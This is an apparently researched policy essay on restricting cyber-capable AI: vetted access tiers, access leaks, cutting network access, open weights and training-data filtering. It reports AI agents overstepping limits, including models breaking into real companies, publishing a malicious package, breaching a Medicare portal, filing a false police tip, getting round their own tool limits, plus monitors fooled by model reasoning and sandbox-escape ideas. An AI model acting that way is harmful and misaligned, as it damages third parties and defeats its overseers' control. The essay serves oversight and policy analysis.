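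| Model | Who got it first | What everyone else had | How access widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four research institutions | Smaller versions | OpenAI publishes the next size after reviewing the evidence |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Weaker Claude models | Anthropic builds safeguards for models of this class |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders | GPT-5.5 with its usual refusals | OpenAI vets more applicants |
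| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing members | Fable 5, with risky requests blocked | Anthropic verifies more applicants |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cybersecurity experts | Older Gemini models | Google judges Argon robust enough |

GPT-2's staged release ended with everything available for anyone to download. The paired models have no such final stage, so users have to qualify for the less restricted version, and this requirement may stay in place indefinitely.

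### How a company checks its users

Anthropic publishes the most detailed rules on who qualifies for early access. In October 2026 it moved Glasswing's members into an expanded scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the scheme's three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
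| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must also show that they do this work professionally. A testing firm can show this with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized applicant together with the US government.

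Approval doesn't remove all limits. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It generally requires users to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it finds any. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* leaves more of the monitoring to the customer. Google runs background checks on organisations before giving them access. They may then give access only to their internal security teams, must track what those employees do, and may not share or resell the model.

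These checks are much better at establishing who somebody is than what that person will do, because a dishonest employee of a genuine security firm can still prove their identity. Monitoring is of limited help, since a break-in test is legal only if the system's owner agreed to it, which monitoring may not reveal. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and asks organisations to attest that they have the required security controls, but the reliability of an attestation depends on the organisation making it.

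Vetting also gets harder as the number of applicants grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of applicants are dishonest, and that the checks catch 95% of those but wrongly reject 2% of honest applicants. With 200 applicants, two are dishonest, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them gets in. With 100,000 applicants, about 50 dishonest ones get in and 1,980 honest ones are rejected. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best defensive tools, so it will face the problem at the larger scale.

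A way around this is to give people the model's results without the model. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't ask it to write an attack. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly. This seems right, and removing that control makes the user's identity matter less. It still matters, because a list of flaws is valuable to anyone who plans to attack the software. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns.

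### Leaks through people with access

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and then used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. That statement does not confirm that the access took place.

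One member of the group reportedly worked for one of the few contractors that help Anthropic develop its models, so stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have kept the group out. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access two weeks after the launch. Anthropic hosted the model, so it had the power to cut these users off, but if the report is right, it either hadn't noticed them or hadn't managed to stop them.

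Each additional partner increases the chance that access will leak. If each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.995^50) and about 63% with 200. Each organisation's risk may also rise once attackers know it has access. Justin Beals, a security executive, warned in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) that organisations with access become "high-value targets".

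### Who is left out

Anthropic chose partners by how many people an attack on their code could hurt. This favours big suppliers, with good reason. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a clinic in Nairobi that has no part in Glasswing gets the repair too. But the clinic's appointment system, which a local contractor wrote, remains unrepaired.

All of the launch partners were American. The June expansion reached countries friendly to the United States. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of fourteen, including Australia and South Korea, with none in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access as well. Anthropic has said that it intends to expand access much further, but also that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A grid operator in a country on bad terms with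 the US probably has little chance of getting top-tier access, however well it protects its systems.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access as individuals, and in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure such projects. But maintainers may lack time more than access. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that some had asked the company to send them flaws more slowly because they needed time to design the repairs. A tool that finds more flaws does little for a volunteer with a day job unless it also does much of the fixing.

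### The charge that scarcity sells

Critics have long suspected that calling a model dangerous is a way to advertise it. In 2019 EFF, a digital-rights group, complained about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. Seven years later the stakes for the companies were much higher. Axios observed that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI limit frightening abilities to trusted users while still making money from them, at a time when both were considering selling shares to the public. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

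Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is a great way to build buzz, but he thought Anthropic's caution was warranted. He checked one of its claims by finding the OpenBSD fix in the public code, and the lines around it were indeed about 27 years old. Epoch and the British government's testers have since confirmed that the model was unusually capable. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the danger, but it may still have profited from it, which would give the company a reason to keep access scarce for longer than safety requires.

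Early access also benefits incumbents. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, and they could learn to work with Mythos months before a start-up that competes with them. Admission itself is worth something to a vendor, and Escape, a security company, announced its admission to OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes on consecutive days. Supporters of admitting the largest firms first usually argue that these firms protect the most people. That is a good reason to let Cisco scan the software in its own routers first, but a much weaker reason to let it build the model into products for sale before its rivals can. A developer could allow the scanning immediately and set a single date for all qualified vendors to begin commercial use.

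*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, instead of the developer, mainly to widen the range of uses that early testing covers. A board could also reassure auditors who feared losing their access if they published unflattering results. Glasswing's partners might have the same fear, and their praise for Mythos Preview is part of the public evidence about the model. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing. For now, Anthropic runs the programme itself and shares only the review of its highest tier with the US government.

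## Limits on network access

Vetting controls who uses a model but does not affect what the model does by itself. To control that, a developer can limit what the model connects to. The oldest proposal of this kind is to give a powerful AI no internet connection. AI companies dropped the idea when they began selling products that browse the web, but parts of it came back in 2026 after several models attacked real organisations during tests.

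### The proposal to keep AI in a box

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper about AIs that only answer questions, which they called oracles. People would keep an oracle on an isolated computer, read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because it could use the people who talk to it to escape. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had tested this by playing a confined AI in text chats, and he twice persuaded the other player to let him out.

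In 2016, the computer scientists James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy warned that testing a very capable AI might itself be unsafe, since the AI could have reasons to tamper with the test or copy itself onto the internet. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they called for test software that guards against information leaks, manipulation of people outside the container, and attacks on the container from within.

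One reason to cut off network access is that the flaw-finding model could otherwise attack a thousand hospitals in a night, without a person having to act on its findings.

Network access could also let a system that got hold of its own weights send them to a rented server, where its developer couldn't switch the copy off. And many things a system can do online are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a company's records or sending its customers' data to a stranger.

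The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, repeated the warning in an essay for Time magazine in April 2023. He wrote that the industry had already ignored conventional advice against teaching powerful AI to code, connecting it to the internet, offering it through a public API, and starting an arms race.

### Five grades of connection

A connection can be partial, and most of the practical choices lie somewhere between a sealed computer and free use of the internet.

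| Grade | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Direct attacks on outside systems, and copying over the network | The model has no current information and can't do any online task |
| A stored copy of the web | The same, though the model can study whatever is in the copy | The copy goes out of date, and somebody has to build it |
| Reading approved sites | Posting, buying, logging in, and visits to unlisted sites | Somebody has to maintain the list, and useful sites will be missing |
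| Acting with permission | Serious actions that no person has seen | The user's time and attention |
| Free action | Nothing, unless other safeguards work | The developer depends on the model's behaviour and on monitoring |

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story in which a company keeps its AI offline and gives it a stored copy of much of the web. This arrangement would work quite well for a model that finds software flaws. The model could read programming manuals and old security reports, but it couldn't reach a hospital's computers. However, it wouldn't know about patches released after the copy was made.

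Even with read-only web access, a model that can see a customer's private files could leak them, because requesting a page means sending out an address, and an address can contain information. When Anthropic started selling a page-reading tool for Claude, *Claude API* (Willison, 2025) highlighted the company's warning about this risk. Anthropic advised customers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive, and it stopped Claude from making up addresses. A page can also contain text that tricks the model into following a stranger's instructions.

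Asking the user for permission works well for rare, important steps like paying a bill, but badly for long jobs. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) might take 500 steps in a day. If each approval took ten seconds, the user would spend 83 minutes on them. Most people would soon start clicking "yes" without reading.

### How products left the rule behind

AI systems were given access to the internet in small steps, and each had a reasonable defence. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a research model that searched the web to answer questions. Its developers judged that the model was nowhere near capable enough to exploit live access dangerously, but said the risk would grow as models became more capable.

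In March 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browsing tool. The tool could retrieve pages but couldn't submit forms, so it belonged to the reading grade, though it wasn't limited to a short list of approved sites. Operator, released in January 2025, could click and type on websites for the user. It prompted the user for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and handed control back when a site required a password or payment details.

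OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Dots can act almost freely. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), a Dot can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts its user connects, and can do so proactively.

Armstrong and his co-authors were worried about an AI far more intelligent than people, not a chatbot that looked up train times in 2023, so it would be unfair to say that these products prove the old rule wrong or that they all broke it. But the rule never specified how capable an AI had to be before it applied. Customers wanted agents that could book trains as well as look up times, and each product needed only to look like a modest step from the one before. A moving baseline creates the same problem for marginal risk.

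### What happened in 2026

Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline, which led to four break-ins. Anthropic analysed the break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open.

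Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was online. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company, and stopped after working out that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task.

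Anthropic first described the cases it knew about as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It retracted much of this in September. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had looked like the well-behaved one, also continued in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

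OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July began when its models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed. A careful check of the settings wouldn't have prevented this, though it would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents.

The AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 network access, as it normally did in hacking tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. The institute's August report found no resulting real-world harm and said that the model hadn't escaped its sandbox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. In October Anthropic wrote that the actions had affected real people and organisations. Both statements can be true, since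 an intrusion can affect somebody without doing lasting damage, but Anthropic's sounds more worrying.

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on June 19. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, first tried and failed to get private data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been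 compromised.

The Medicare case is the most useful for judging the old proposal because the task was ordinary. A rule that applied only to hacking tests would not have covered it. Read-only access would have been enough for the assignment, though that limit would have helped only if it had held.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes similar trouble with limits. Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and obtained data that a site had reserved for people with a token or a paid account. It also found a way around the limits on its own page-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and found that their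 effects were minimal.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder on July 18, through a site that collects real ones. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam. The incident required only a live connection and a badly designed task, and the model would have passed any test of hacking skill as harmless.

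Two other companies also had incidents. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The next month, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Four leading developers had lost control of a model's network connection in the same year, which makes it hard to blame one careless team.

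*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This restores, at least for tests, the rule that the industry had abandoned. But it doesn't cover staff using Claude for their own work, which is how some of the October cases arose, and customers' agents also keep their web access.

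### Who noticed, and how late

The developers found most of these incidents themselves, usually by reviewing old records. The table lists the 2026 dates that the companies or victims have published.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 |
| Three other Claude models | April onwards | July 24 | July 27 |
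| OpenAI agent and Medicare | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the police | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 |

Most of the victims had not detected the intrusions, including the first two companies that Anthropic managed to reach. The only outside defence known to have worked was at PyPI, the public software library where Mythos 5 had uploaded its package. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

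Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found three incidents within a day. Its files had contained the evidence since April. Each run had lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone monitoring it to intervene. The January case took longer to find because Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An automatic first pass had selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review.

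OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. It sent the report to Services Australia's email address for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15. Information Age found that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed. His government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

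Philadelphia police waited 81 days to learn who had sent a false homicide tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them two days before publishing its account of the incident. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

### What would make the rule enforceable

Somebody has to be able to detect a breach, which should be fairly easy for a sealed test because the rule is simple. Before each run, a person can try to open an outside website from the test machine. If a page loads, the test isn't sealed. Irregular and Anthropic would both have found the open connection this way within minutes. Their misunderstanding suggests that one named party should be responsible for the check, and the public would have more reason to trust the result if that party didn't work for the developer.

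In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a list of practices. Hacking tests should run without internet access by default, connected only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first let the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside it.

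The list also covers the wording of prompts, which should give the model an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about its surroundings ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim turns out to be false, the model has a reason to doubt everything else it sees. None of the prompts in the four Claude incidents specified which systems were off limits.

Limits on network access also require logs, and reviewing only a small sample of them is likely to miss rare break-ins. Anthropic had been reviewing most test transcripts only by sampling them afterward. Its first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into something. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99^6), and a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

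Reading every transcript isn't enough to detect every breach, because transcripts contain the model's own account of events. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that the internet was simulated. A record of network traffic is much harder to dispute. In a test with no permitted connections, any successful connection to the outside is a breach, regardless of the model's reasoning. The record should be kept outside the sandbox, where the model can't change it.

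Companies have also started to monitor models as they work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new system should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This is a big improvement on 54 days, but it is still half the time the malicious package was online. Anthropic's automatic block has no such delay, and in trials on the earlier incidents, the company found that the block caught them reliably.

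A duty to report incidents would help, but only once a developer has discovered them. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of personal data. Under a similar deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about August 15, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. Services Australia would still have known nothing for the first eight weeks. A reporting rule should therefore also require developers to search their records for incidents, or it would reward those that search least. Governments that want to hear about incidents quickly should also give developers a contact who is available day and night.

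These duties have to begin before public release. The Medicare agent was internal, the research model was not a product, and Mythos 5 was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. A law that takes effect when customers get access would have applied too late in all three cases. A sensible starting point is when a developer first lets a model act through tools, at least for models above some level of hacking ability, so that a student testing a small model doesn't need an inspector. Such a threshold would miss some embarrassing cases, such as the police tip, but it would catch most of the dangerous ones.

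Somebody also needs the power to act on a breach. Anthropic can stop giving its models to a testing company that ignores its list, but nobody has comparable power over Anthropic. It agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. This arrangement is generous, and it remains in place even though the company's first explanation of what went wrong no longer stands. But Anthropic chose the investigator and could have decided against having one. Governments are beginning to take an interest, and the European Commission reportedly plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

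Even well-enforced limits on network access would not cover anyone running downloaded weights. The limits therefore mainly protect against accidents and misbehaviour at the developer, and should be judged on whether they prevent those.

### Whether sealed tests are realistic enough

Many testers reasonably dislike sealed environments because a real attacker can look up manuals and download tools. A model tested without these may do worse than it would if a criminal used it, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

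The problem is worse for tests of behaviour. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations, and in one of them Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In a simulated version of the package incident, though, the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet. Its tests before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 could behave this badly, and Anthropic learned this from an accident on the live internet.

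The objection is fairly weak when the goal is to measure ability. Testers can copy manuals, tools and practice targets into the sealed environment, and most of Anthropic's hacking tests were meant to work without a connection. A live connection can also spoil the measurement. If a model can't solve the exercise and attacks a stranger's server instead, the testers learn little about whether it could have broken into the intended target.

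Nothing fully replaces the real internet for testing how AI systems behave, but the owners of other systems on the internet haven't agreed to take part. In the British test, 9 of 43 runs went out of scope. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one unauthorised action. The AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

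An agent tested only in sealed environments will first use the real internet when it is working for a customer, with access to that customer's email account and credit card. A developer could reduce this risk by expanding access in stages, starting with a stored copy of the web and then allowing read-only access through a gateway that records every request. For the last stage, it could recruit companies that agree to be targets and limit the agent's connection to them. Similarly, Anthropic will consider allowing internet access when outside tests of its unreleased models need it, after working out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

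## Withholding model weights, and how the same abilities spread anyway

A developer can record an agent's requests, check who opens an account and shut a model down only if it runs the model itself. Publishing the weights means losing all of these controls at once, so companies often keep the weights of their best models private even when they sell access to almost anyone. How much this protects people depends on how soon the same abilities reach the public some other way.

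### Why nobody can take weights back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or monitor their use, and people with a copy can remove the model's trained refusals.

Tse and colleagues point out that a single skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without that skill to download. Further training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Repairs spread slowly because everyone who has built on the weights must install the corrected version, and some never will.

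A developer has to judge an open model by the worst version somebody could make from it. OpenAI tried to do this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, and that other open models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could increase biological risk, but went ahead, partly because the increase looked small.

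### The case for publishing anyway

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the risk of misuse from open-weight models as persistent and irreversible. But the institute's own researchers rely on such models, because some studies of what happens inside a model need the weights. Outside auditors can also examine a published model without asking the developer's permission.

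Downloadable models also help protect privacy, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. And the provider can't change or retire that copy after the hospital has spent a year testing it.

Open models also push prices down. In AISI's tests, a long simulated intrusion cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. A small security firm or a small criminal gang could run DeepSeek V4-Pro dozens of times for the price of one run with Claude.

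For people far from the big AI companies, a model they can own may be the only one that suits them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves by phone without a signal. Mozilla makes an open-source browser and is not a neutral observer, but its examples are good. They involve small, specialised models, though, which hardly anyone proposes to restrict. A limit on frontier weights would instead affect someone like a programmer in Nairobi who wants to adapt the best general-purpose model and whose employer isn't on any developer's list of partners.

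The size of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open models contribute to the economy, so they had to infer it from related work, such as an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to countries' GDP. Open-source software is a reasonable comparison for ordinary models, but a worse one for a model that can hack into hospitals, because most open-source programs don't have that ability.

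The argument about defence is the most disputed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate OpenAI's attack after commercial models had refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

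Both are probably right about the cases they have in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, but most hospitals don't, so they would benefit mainly through the companies that protect them.

### Proposals for degrees of openness

Several recent proposals try to keep most of these benefits by restricting only the most dangerous weights. *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), by Özcan and colleagues, would let developers publish a model only with credible evidence that they can control its risks. Most current models would probably stay open. If a model is above a danger threshold but still valuable to science, developers could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a closed environment without downloading the weights. The most capable models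 might never qualify for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without access to them.

Developers have not agreed on how dangerous a model must be before its weights should be withheld. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter security because it might help people make weapons. That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek published an update of its R1 model, which by July was ahead of Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody was required to check before DeepSeek published the update.

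A threshold also has to specify in whose hands the model is dangerous. Under Zhang's taxonomy, which appeared online in August 2026, developers would describe the attacker before they start testing, using six attributes with four or five levels each.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into an existing product | Invents new methods |
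| Knowledge of the subject, such as hacking | None | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person, or a few who share every job | A lasting institution |
| Equipment | What anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

The levels combine into 12,500 possible attackers, so a developer can test only a few. The purpose is to show which ones it chose. If one company tests the flaw-finder with a novice who has a weekend and $500, and another tests it with a trained team that has six months, both may report on "misuse by non-state attackers" and reach opposite conclusions. Zhang compares this to ratings of companies' environmental and social records, where agencies picked different attributes and their scores often disagreed.

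Zhang deliberately leaves open how much risk is acceptable and how to stage a release. But the taxonomy shows why open weights need a stricter test. A company that hosts the flaw-finder can try to keep out the well-funded team while serving everybody else, but publishing the weights gives access to all 12,500, including that team.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* links the assessment to a release decision and sorts models into three zones. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.

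| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is acceptable even if someone alters the model maliciously | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Releases in stages, hosts the model, or limits downloads to vetted users |
| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

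A model's zone depends on the danger it poses and on societal resilience, which is how much harm a society can withstand. The danger comes from where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what those people could get it to do after altering it. A model moves towards red when the danger grows faster than the resilience.

The flaw-finder might start in the red zone because thousands of hospitals run software it can break into. If the hospitals repaired that software, the same weights could move to yellow. They could move back if someone built a tool that let the model carry out long attacks by itself. Under the framework, developers should repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training, the tools or the form of release. But if a model turns red after publication, the developer can't do much beyond helping others defend themselves.

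Resilience is a sensible factor to include but difficult to apply. Tse and colleagues refer to the society that receives the model, but published weights reach every society at once. A bank in Singapore may be ready for the flaw-finding model years before a clinic in Malawi is. The framework doesn't settle whether the developer should wait until the clinic is ready, and it relies on an overall judgement instead of a score for each factor.

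Tse and colleagues present Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of good practice. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then customers got hosted access, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that open models are less safe.

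Other evidence about the model's abilities points the same way. In October, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks at about $1,000 each, just above the lowest of Zhang's levels for money. It is hard to see how a model with this ability and such weak safeguards meets the framework's condition for the green zone, that the risk stays acceptable after malicious changes. Z.AI could answer that it released the model in stages, but the last stage was still publication, and a staged release that always ends in publication only delays the risk.

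### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

If people can remove a model's safeguards, a developer could try to publish a model without dangerous abilities. The most promising way is to remove dangerous material from its training text, because nobody can restore an ability the model never had.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for fairly small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models this material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models whose developers had added safeguards after the original training, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

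Filtering training data has two known weaknesses. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody gives it the relevant documents, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers also have not established which training material produces which ability. The second problem is probably worse for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous and keep nearly all of medicine, but writing secure code requires knowing a lot about how insecure code fails.

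Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from a leading model's training before publishing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The share of the test that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That might hinder an attacker who needs one particular attack to work, but not one who can attack whichever of many targets is vulnerable.

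The cut may also be easier to reverse than the biology research suggests. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could only have filtered the data for that later training, and the published weights still contain whatever the base had learned about hacking. In the biology research, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, which made the gap in their models' knowledge so hard to fill.

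Moonshot still deserves credit. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the company announced the reduction together with the model, amid growing fear of AI-powered attacks, and Maier calls its account of its measurements unusually frank for a launch post. Moonshot also gave up part of a benchmark score it could have advertised. But the figures are self-reported, and according to them the new model is much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

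### How a withheld ability gets out

While some developers publish weights and others filter them, a company that withholds its weights altogether can still lose its lead in several ways.

The simplest way for an ability to spread is for a rival to build it too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found that these two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. OpenAI can't have copied a model like that in 16 days. Both companies had similar talent, similar chips and the same published research, and each would have reached this level of ability even if the other had closed, so protecting Anthropic's weights could not have stopped OpenAI.

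One careless or disloyal person is enough to leak a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. This was similar to the vetted downloads that Özcan and colleagues recommend. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download, as The Verge reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Meta asked websites to take down copies, with little effect. The French company Mistral also had a model leaked in January 2024, by an employee of one of its early customers. Biobank-style vetting works for medical data partly because a stolen record is of little use to most people, whereas thousands of people wanted LLaMA.

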